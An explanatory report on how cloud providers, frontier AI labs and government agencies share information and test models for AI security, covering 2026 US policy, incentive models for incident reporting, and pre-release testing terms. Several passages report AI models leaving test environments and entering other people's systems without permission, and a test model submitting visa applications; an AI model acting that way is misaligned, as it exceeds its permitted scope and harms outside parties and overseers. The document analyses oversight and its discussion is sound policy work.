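# How cloud providers and frontier AI labs work with governments on AI security: roles, procedures and incentives

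## The companies, the agencies and what each can see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies train and run them on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and two kinds of company do most of the work of securing them. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, own data centres and rent out computing power. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the models. Governments own few of these data centres or models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the US National Security Agency, starts his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* from this dependence: the US government is one of the largest customers of a technology it could not build itself.

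The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines "AI security" to cover protective measures "to ensure the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment". Confidentiality mainly means that nobody copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever holds them run it without its developer. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the training data or the model, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The definition also includes chips, servers, networks and cloud services, so it applies to a cloud provider's data centres as well as a lab's training code.

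AI safety concerns what a model does even when nobody has attacked it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the alignment of a model with human values as its example of safety, and protection against cyberattack as its example of security. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps a customer write a computer worm, and under the memorandum's wording that would not be a security failure. In practice, safety and security overlap. The National Security Agency's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* puts protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" under security, which includes a good deal of a model's behaviour. Government testers also study what a model could do to other people's computers, which is a question about the model's abilities, whatever the testers' office is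 called.

### What a cloud provider can observe

Large and small cloud providers collect customers' names, billing addresses, bank and card details, tax identifiers, IP addresses and device types, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which drew on privacy policies and interviews. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake the billing record of which hardware they rented and for how many hours. Providers also log power consumption and the traffic between machines for maintenance, and some log how busy each chip is. Customers can disguise those signals only by running their work less efficiently.

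From such records a cloud can estimate how much computing a customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum:

Computing used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer that runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 90 days performs about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is over the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but under the 10^26 threshold that the United States used until 2025. The total is an upper limit for any single model, since the customer may have split the time among several jobs. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total twice a year to the US export-control bureau or an accredited auditor.

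The records also give a fair idea of what kind of work a customer is running. A large training run keeps its chips evenly busy for weeks, produces regular patterns of traffic between them and sends little to the internet. Researchers who trained classifiers on a public set of about 3,000 workloads identified AI work with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this carries over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be far too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against a customer trying to fool them. Accuracy also drops when a customer splits one training run across several providers, and the providers can then total the computing used only by pooling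 their records.

Cloud providers usually cannot see their customers' code and data, because they design their services not to inspect them. A provider may therefore store a model's weights for years and know the size of the files and which account fetched them, without knowing what the model can do. Confidential computing, which runs work in a sealed part of the hardware, might one day let a customer prove facts about a model without revealing the model itself. Until then, Heim and colleagues conclude, a provider can easily cut off an account but cannot single out one model running inside it.

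This gives cloud providers little information for catching misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reviews the options. Identity checks face the objection that they conflict with privacy rules. When customers run their own models on rented hardware, reading their content may require advances in confidential computing. Watching for unusual computing patterns could detect something like a mass search for software flaws, but only if the search uses enough computing to stand out from customers' other activity, and nobody knows whether it does or will.

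All of this applies to a cloud provider that rents out hardware. A provider that sells ready-made access to a model runs the service itself, so it has usage records for that model and can stop offering it.

### What a frontier lab can observe

A lab that serves its own model sees the prompts, the answers and the account behind them, which the cloud provider does not. It can notice that forty accounts are asking variations of one question, or that a customer's requests have shifted from debugging code to breaking into systems. How far back it can look depends on what it keeps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI holds logs for 30 days to detect abuse and makes zero-retention exceptions, while Google's customers opt in to audit logs. Labs may therefore be least able to reconstruct the traffic of the customers who take the most care over privacy.

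The lab also knows the model's history, because its staff watched the training, ran the tests and saw how the model behaved before they added safeguards (the further training, filters and account checks that stop it from helping with dangerous requests). Outsiders get this knowledge only if the lab shares it. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards.

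A lab can't see how its model is used once somebody else runs it. Ansari distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user who queries it and the person who fine-tunes it, or trains it further for their own purpose. If the deployer is another company, it may hold the only logs. If a thief has the weights, or the lab has published them, there are no logs, and fine-tuning can remove the model's built-in safeguards. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, checking or restricting a model in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

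Three hypothetical cases show what each party can see. In the first, a criminal with a stolen credit card uses a lab's chat service to write malware. The lab has the whole conversation, while the cloud provider hosting the service records only slightly more activity on a cluster. In the second, the criminal rents chips from the cloud provider and runs a freely downloadable model, so the provider has a customer name and some power readings, and the lab has nothing. In the third, a very large file leaves a lab's storage at three in the morning. The provider can see the transfer, but only the lab can tell whether an engineer was moving a model to a new data centre. In all three cases, neither company knows whether the person involved works for a foreign intelligence service, but a government might.

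### Companies that are both

The roles of cloud provider and AI lab overlap in practice. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, rents computing to other developers and has invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, hosts it and resells its models through Azure. Amazon has much the same relationship with Anthropic. Microsoft also builds its own models, and the NIST announcement of May 2026 lists it as a developer alongside Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI.

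Much of the case for involving cloud providers rests on their being outsiders who can check what a lab reports. When Google's lab uses Google's chips, there is no outside provider to do this. Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape scrutiny by recording its own computing use as "internal". Under that rule, the company would owe the records, but it would still be vouching for itself.

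| Party | What it knows | What it can switch off | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud renting out hardware | Paying customer, chips and hours, power, network traffic, size of stored files | A customer's account | From labs, the purpose of a job or transfer; from governments, warnings about hostile customers |
| Cloud reselling a lab's model | The same, plus usage records for that model | The model on its own platform, for one customer or all | The lab's knowledge of what misuse of the model looks like |
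| Frontier lab | Prompts and accounts on its own service, test results, training history | Accounts and models on its own service, but no copy held elsewhere | From clouds, physical and network security and logs; from governments, the identity of attackers |
| Government testers (CAISSI, UK AISI) | How models from several labs perform on the same tests | Nothing | Early access to models, including versions without safeguards |
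| Security agencies (NSA, CISA) | Foreign attackers and their methods, weaknesses in government networks | Systems on government networks | Traces of attacks from company logs |
| Regulators (US export-control bureau, EU AI Office) | What companies report or hand over on demand | Exports, or a model's sale in the EU | Records that they can check against a company's own account |

### The public bodies

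Most of the agencies involved are American, and several changed their names in the autumn of 2026. Trump had directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests models under voluntary agreements and is the industry's main point of contact in Washington. It sits in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
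- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, works with companies on threats to AI systems.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Its binding directives apply to civilian agencies and not to private companies.
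- The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI tools find, a task that Trump gave it in June 2026.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, enforces controls on exports, including exports of advanced AI chips.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no regulatory powers of its own.
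- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents from developers, and the Commission can fine them.

CAISSI has the widest remit of the American bodies that deal with labs, but few resources. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had earlier reported that the British body had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the United States has the smaller testing office, although it has most of the labs. CAISSI's place in the government is also changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior officials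 would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

In mid-2026, the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the department's own testing centre, which had the technical knowledge, played only a peripheral part.

### From the 2023 commitments to NSPM-11

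In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, among them outside testing of their models and better protection of model weights. President Joe Biden made some of these commitments mandatory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the order, cloud providers were also to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed the detailed rule on identity checks in early 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted it to cover American customers too, so that officials could compare a lab's report with its cloud provider's usage records.

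Testing stayed voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duties, but the testing continued. Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role largely unchanged. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

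Two documents issued in June 2026 set the present policy. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government their most cyber-capable models before release, and it states that the scheme must not be read as a licensing requirement. NSPM-11 followed three days later and replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, offer companies help with security, and drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

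The two experts who assessed the memorandum together disagree about how sharp a break this is. Nguyen sees testing move from a civilian standards body to the national security agencies, while Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change. On testing, the evidence so far fits Horowitz's view a little better, since CAISI signed three new agreements the month before and CAISSI still leads the unclassified work. However, the NSA's director now decides which models count as sensitive. The change is much larger for cloud providers, and it dates from January 2025. Biden's order gave them duties of their own, but Order 14409 addresses AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure and does not mention cloud providers. NSPM-11 names cloud services once, in a definition.

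## What a company gains and loses by cooperating

Most of what the US government wants from AI companies is voluntary, so each company can weigh its own interests before it shares a model, a log file or an account of an incident. Labs and cloud providers stand to gain and lose different things because they have different information and customers.

### What a lab gains and loses

The most obvious gain is government contracts. Federal agencies buy models, and officials who have worked with a lab's engineers on testing may be more willing to trust its products. A lab also gets information it could not collect itself. For example, accounts that look to the lab like ordinary fraud may belong to a foreign intelligence service that the NSA has followed for years. Government testers who have examined several labs' models can also warn a lab of a weakness before release, when fixing it costs little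 and no customer has noticed it.

The other gains are legal and political. Order 14409 makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries (White House, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). In Goryachev's view, set out in a blog post, the testing framework that followed the order gave Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI intellectual-property protection, early access for trusted partners, "government cover" and a hand in setting the threshold for covered models. This is one observer's reading, but the last two gains make commercial sense. If a model does harm, a lab that let officials test it can point to those tests. The tests would not give the lab immunity in court, but they might help it argue that it took reasonable care. A lab that helps set the threshold can argue for one high enough to exclude its own next model.

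Delay is the loss that labs can most easily quantify. The harm from exposed trade secrets is harder to estimate because the lab has to trust the security of whoever receives them. Software companies have had bad experiences with sharing sensitive information. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts how NGSS, a security firm, reported software flaws to CERT, the government-sponsored reporting centre. NGSS then accused CERT of passing the details to third parties, including potential competitors, and broke off relations in January 2003. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

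A lab's lawyers will also worry about liability, because a report to an agency is a dated record that the company knew of a problem, and a plaintiff may later obtain it. Customer confidence is another concern. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 survey in which IT executives worried more about the effect of online breaches on consumer confidence than about the direct financial losses.

Finally, officials who learn more from a company may also intervene more. The export block on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had already shown how far the government could go. In October 2026, a smaller incident drew a response from the White House's new AI task force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the task force's first "action" to an Anthropic test model that, according to a State Department spokesman, had submitted visa applications. Companies also fear that a voluntary system will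 later become mandatory. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that Order 14409 did nothing to calm that fear.

### What a cloud provider gains and loses

Government agencies are large buyers of computing and storage, and a contract to host an agency's systems can outlast several generations of AI models. Cloud providers therefore have at least as much public business at stake as labs. They also have more use than labs for intelligence about particular customers, since a provider is unlikely to discover on its own that a small trading company is a front for a foreign military. If a provider closes an account because of an official's warning and the warning was wrong, the customer may sue, so providers have good reason to want legal protection for acting on warnings.

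A cloud provider that qualifies as a trusted partner would also get early warning of flaws in its own systems, because it could search them with a new model before attackers had the same model. Influence over rules matters less to it for now, because Order 14409 gives cloud providers no duties. A provider might still cooperate in the hope of avoiding future duties, or of shaping the identity checks if a future administration revives them.

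A cloud provider loses little money if government testing delays a lab's model. It can rent its chips to somebody else in the meantime, and if it resells the model, it loses only its share of the sales. The secrets it risks exposing are mostly its customers'. A rival could roughly estimate the size of a lab's next model from a record of how many chips the lab rented and for how long. A provider that released such a record could face a claim for breach of contract, even if it revealed none of its own technology.

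Lost customers are probably the largest cost. Cloud providers promise not to look at what their customers are doing, so a foreign bank or ministry may leave a provider that gives records to the US government, even if the records belong to another customer. Acting against a customer also costs money directly. A provider that cuts off a lab renting 20,000 chips loses that revenue until it finds other customers for the chips, and if it has also invested in the lab, as Amazon has in Anthropic, it loses on its investment too. Cooperating may also bring a rebuke, since officials who learn that a provider hosted an attacker for six months will ask why it did not notice sooner.

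### The price of a month's delay

The figures in this example and the two that follow are illustrations and do not describe any real company. A lab can estimate what it loses by holding back a model for testing as follows:

Cost of delay = annual revenue × share due to the new model × days of delay / 365

If taking part in a voluntary scheme delays a new model by 30 days, a lab with annual revenue of $65 billion would lose about $530 million, assuming the model accounts for 10% of that revenue.

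The real cost may be much lower. Before a release, a lab runs its own safety tests, writes documentation and prepares servers, and government testers can work at the same time. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with work the lab had to do anyway, the delay is ten days and the cost falls to $0.18 billion. The formula also counts revenue rather than profit, so it leaves out the money the lab saves by not serving the model during the delay.

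The loss could also be higher, because the formula leaves out competitors. If a rival releases a similar model during the 30 days, and customers worth 1% of the lab's annual revenue sign one-year contracts with that rival, the lab loses another $0.65 billion, which is more than the entire original estimate. A month's wait is therefore less of a risk to a lab if its rivals have to wait too.

### Whether to report a failure

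Suppose a lab finds that one of its models left a test environment and got into a stranger's server, and nobody outside the company knows yet. Disclosure would drive away customers, lead to legal fees and draw official attention, but it would also bring help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies that notify the police of a breach hope that investigators will catch the culprits and that they will recover some of their losses.

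If the lab hides the incident, there is a chance q that somebody discovers it anyway. The lab then bears the cost C after all, plus an added penalty F for the concealment. On average, hiding costs q(C + F), so a company that cares only about money reports if

C − H < q(C + F)

With C = 100, H = 10 and F = 50, reporting costs the lab 90 and hiding has an expected cost of 150q, where q is the lab's estimate of the chance of discovery. The lab reports only if q is above 0.6. If F rises to 200, the expected cost of hiding rises to 300q and the threshold falls to 0.3.

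More help can lower the threshold as much as a larger penalty does. With F back at 50, raising H from 10 to 55 also brings the threshold down to 0.3. A government that cannot or will not impose penalties could get the same result by giving more help to companies that come forward.

Treating every incident more severely, whether or not the company reported it, has the opposite effect. If officials react so strongly that C doubles to 200, while H and F stay at 10 and 50, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.76. This is because the lab is certain to incur the higher C if it reports, but may avoid it if it hides the incident. To encourage reporting, officials have to treat a company that reported an incident noticeably better than one they caught hiding it.

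Labs have the weakest reason to report the internal failures that governments have no other way of learning about. A model that breaks into another company's server leaves traces there, and the victim may publish them even if the lab reports nothing. If a model misbehaves inside the lab's own network, the only evidence may be in the lab's records and, in part, in its cloud provider's logs.

### Why companies withhold what would help them all

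Unlike a decision to report to the authorities, a company's decision to exchange warnings with other companies also depends on what it expects them to do. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up centres for sharing security information.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. A firm tries to keep this total as low as possible:

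Probability of a breach × loss from a breach + own spending on security

The probability of a breach falls as the firm spends more on security, and as the other firm spends more and shares some of what it has learned. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and both share half of what they know. Under Gordon and colleagues' formula, each firm then spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so it is as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

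In other versions of the model, sharing makes firms either safer or slightly less safe, depending on the version. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that starts receiving information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. A government that promotes sharing to improve security may therefore only reduce what firms spend on it.

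All of this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm decide how much to share, they found only one equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone), in which neither firm shares anything. The model leaves out any profit a firm might make from a competitor's breach, so rivalry doesn't explain this result. Each firm withholds what it knows so that the other keeps spending on security. If firm A shares more, firm B can spend less on its own security, so B learns less and A gets less back.

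The paper proposes a remedy in which the sharing organisation would charge each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then treat the others' losses as its own. For this to work, the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, which Gordon and colleagues call an extreme case. Actual practice at the time was closer to their more pessimistic result. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre.

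A simpler example shows what a membership rule can change. Suppose a firm loses 2 by giving information, through staff time and the risk of leaks, and gains 3 by receiving the other firm's information.

| What the two firms do | Result if anyone may receive | Result if only contributors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 each | 1 each |
| One shares | Sharer −2, withholder 3 | Sharer −2, withholder 0 |
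| Neither shares | 0 each | 0 each |

If firms can receive what others share without contributing, each firm does better by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although both would gain if both shared. If only contributors receive, a firm whose partner shares gets a payoff of 1 by sharing and 0 by withholding, so mutual sharing becomes stable. Mutual withholding is also stable, because a firm that shares alone loses 2.

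Under the second rule, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If p is the chance that the partner will share, a firm gains on average by sharing when p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be above two-thirds. A government can help make sharing worthwhile for a group of companies by contributing first. If every contributor received official intelligence worth more than 2, a firm would gain by sharing even when the other stayed silent, so it would no longer be stable for both to stay silent.

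Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result than Gordon and colleagues by bringing customers into the model. Their firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk of leaks, which would drive customers away. It also makes its competitor's customers more confident, so the competitor can charge more, and this lets the first firm charge more as well. Some sharing therefore pays, although the model's assumptions about leaks rule out full sharing. Firms share more when they are large and when their products are close substitutes, because that is where price competition hurts them most. (Part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices, so their customers do not get the full benefit.)

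Frontier labs are large and sell close substitutes, so by this reasoning they should share more than most companies do. But this result depends on customers finding the cooperation reassuring. If a competitor's sharing puts off a firm's customers, the economic model again predicts no sharing. Business customers may well like to hear that labs warn each other about attackers, but news that a lab's own model has hacked somebody could make them distrust every lab's product. Both papers are theoretical and more than twenty years old, and neither shows how strongly AI companies' customers would react.

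### Whether a promise changes the calculation

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a run of embarrassing disclosures. As Infosecurity Magazine reported, Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

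1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
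4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

A former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, argues against the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires the terms of CFIUS's security agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the accord would not meet that standard. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only in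 the promise to hold meetings. The critic's main objection is that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

The point about wording is slightly too strong, because the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with a vague promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The complaint about verification holds up better. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, whose findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to show these findings to the government or the public.

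Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord, calling it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump described the standards as "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing". The signatories themselves acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law. If that happens, companies that already have auditors and board committees will find the change easier, and legislators will be able to use the accord as a model.

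The accord sets no waiting period, so it neither lengthens any lab's delay nor reduces what the lab loses by delaying. If the signatories had agreed to wait for each other, they would worry less about losing customers to a faster rival.

The accord's effect on reporting is small but probably not zero. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee mean that more people may know about an incident, which raises the chance that it comes out. Suppose the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With an added penalty of 50, the lab still does better by hiding the incident, because reporting is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is above 0.6. With a penalty of 200, the lab would already have been on the verge of reporting before it signed. The accord contains no penalty. A company that breaks a promise made in public, beside the president, may suffer some embarrassment, but it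 is hard to say how much that would matter.

The accord could do most to encourage sharing between companies, but its effect there depends on the rules. If anyone may receive what others contribute, a company that promises to share has no reason to keep its promise. If only contributors may receive, each company mainly needs to believe that the others will take part, and a public promise followed by regular meetings might raise that belief above two-thirds. The critic's argument that the accord leaves incentives unchanged is then less damaging, because the incentives would already favour sharing once enough companies expected it. But the signatories agreed only to discuss standards and best practices. They did not agree to exchange incident reports or to exclude a company that contributes nothing.

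Two of the three largest cloud providers are also missing from the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord focuses on companies that train and deploy frontier models, which may partly explain the absences, though Microsoft develops models of its own. Google did sign, but the four layers cover its models and not the customers who rent its chips. The accord does not change a cloud provider's reasons for reporting on its customers or keeping quiet about them.

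### What followed the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson's presence may matter for the accord because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In principle, the commission could have grounds for a case if a company made a public safety promise and then ignored it. The force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

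The force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In terms of the reporting example, the warning was an attempt to raise F. But a company cannot easily weigh a penalty of unknown size, and if it expects the same anger whether it reports or not, the warning also raises C, which makes silence more attractive.

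On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's list:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
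- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance with the accord.

The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) makes clear, but its deadlines answer part of the criticism about verification. Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, and a company without one would find that awkward to explain if the other five had hired theirs. The quality of the auditor is harder to judge from outside, because the companies write their own minimum standards and the published milestones set no date for sharing an auditor's findings outside the company.

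## Giving a government access to a model before release

Under the accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors. American and British government testers separately check the same models, but only if the developer gives them access. They prefer to test a model before release, because a dangerous ability is easiest to contain while nobody outside the lab can use it.

Section 3 of Order 14409 sets out the newest American procedure. The White House finished the detailed framework in August 2026 and kept it secret, so the order's text in the Federal Register is the best public guide to how the process should work.

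### Asking whether a model is covered

The procedure applies to covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer may ask whether a model is covered while still developing it, before setting a release date. Officials assess the model with a classified set of tests, and the NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

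The developer can't tell whether its model crosses the threshold, because it doesn't know where the threshold lies. It can compare the model with earlier ones that the government has ruled on, but this helps little if the new model is much stronger than any of them. Asking the government also reveals that a strong model is coming, which a lab may not want to disclose months ahead.

The threshold measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers but very good at helping somebody design a pathogen. The developer could still take such a model to CAISSI, whose remit includes biological and chemical risks.

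### Agreeing the terms

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early for defensive work. If a lab planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March and sell it to everybody on 1 April, the government's access could begin as early as the end of January, two months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that offered five would still be within the order's wording.

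Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. For the imaginary lab with annual revenue of $65 billion, 10% of it from the new model, 90 days of pure delay would cost about $1.6 billion, compared with $530 million for 30 days.

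The lab and the government also have to agree on how the government will protect what it receives. The order lists the subjects: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that a government employee or contractor leaks or steals the model. Limits on use could matter just as much, because the NSA spies on foreign networks, and a model that is good at hacking might be useful to it for spying as well as testing.

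A&O Shearman advises developers to consider which materials they will share, who will receive them, and whether the recipients will adequately protect model weights and trade secrets. A lab would be wise to get commitments on these points in a contract, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

### Choosing the form of access

The order does not specify what kind of "access" the government gets. Testers might send prompts to a model on the lab's servers, as a customer would. Or the lab might copy the weights onto government computers, where the testers could retrain the model and study its internal workings.

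The lab and the government must also decide whether the safeguards stay on during testing. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 requests to write attack code, but writes working code for 60 of the 100 once the lab removes its safeguards. Testers who had only the guarded version might think the model was weak. They need the unguarded version to learn what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get the model to do. They also need the guarded version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

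| Form of access | What testers can find out | What the lab risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's servers, safeguards on | What an ordinary customer could obtain, and how easily a jailbreak works | Little, since the lab can watch and stop the tests |
| Lab's servers, safeguards off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Misuse of a tester's account |
| Weights on government computers | The same, plus the effect of retraining, with the test questions hidden from the lab | Theft of the weights, and uses that the lab cannot see |
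| Working inside the lab | How the lab trains, monitors and uses its models | Exposure of trade secrets well beyond one model |

Where the model runs matters most for classified tests. If it runs on the lab's servers, the lab's staff could read the prompts and learn what the government is testing for. The NSA could give some of those staff security clearances, or run the model on its own machines or in a cloud provider's data centre for classified work. Section 3 leaves this open and gives cloud providers no role as hosts.

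A cloud provider that hosted the tests would hold a copy of an unreleased model and would have to keep its staff away from the weights and the test records. Its bill would also be sensitive, because it would show that a test was taking place and roughly how much hardware the model needed. A host that also builds models would have a conflict of interest. If Google's cloud hosted government tests of an Anthropic model, Google's AI lab would gain from knowing that a launch was near, so Google would have to prevent employees who knew about the tests from telling the lab.

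Cloud providers also take part as model developers. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have testing agreements with CAISI, and they have the same concerns about delay and trade secrets for their own models as any other lab.

### Testing, results and release

Testers try to find out the most a model can do, which takes more work than giving it a fixed exam. AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step, are particularly hard to test. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but it can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to read the whole record of its steps. Kapoor says no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

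Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials could tell a lab that its model is covered without saying why. This would protect the classified tests, but the lab would learn little about what to fix.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Section 3 has no provision for bad test results. Its bar on mandatory licensing applies only to that section, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in mid-2026. A&O Shearman think taking part may prove close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

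### The older agreements

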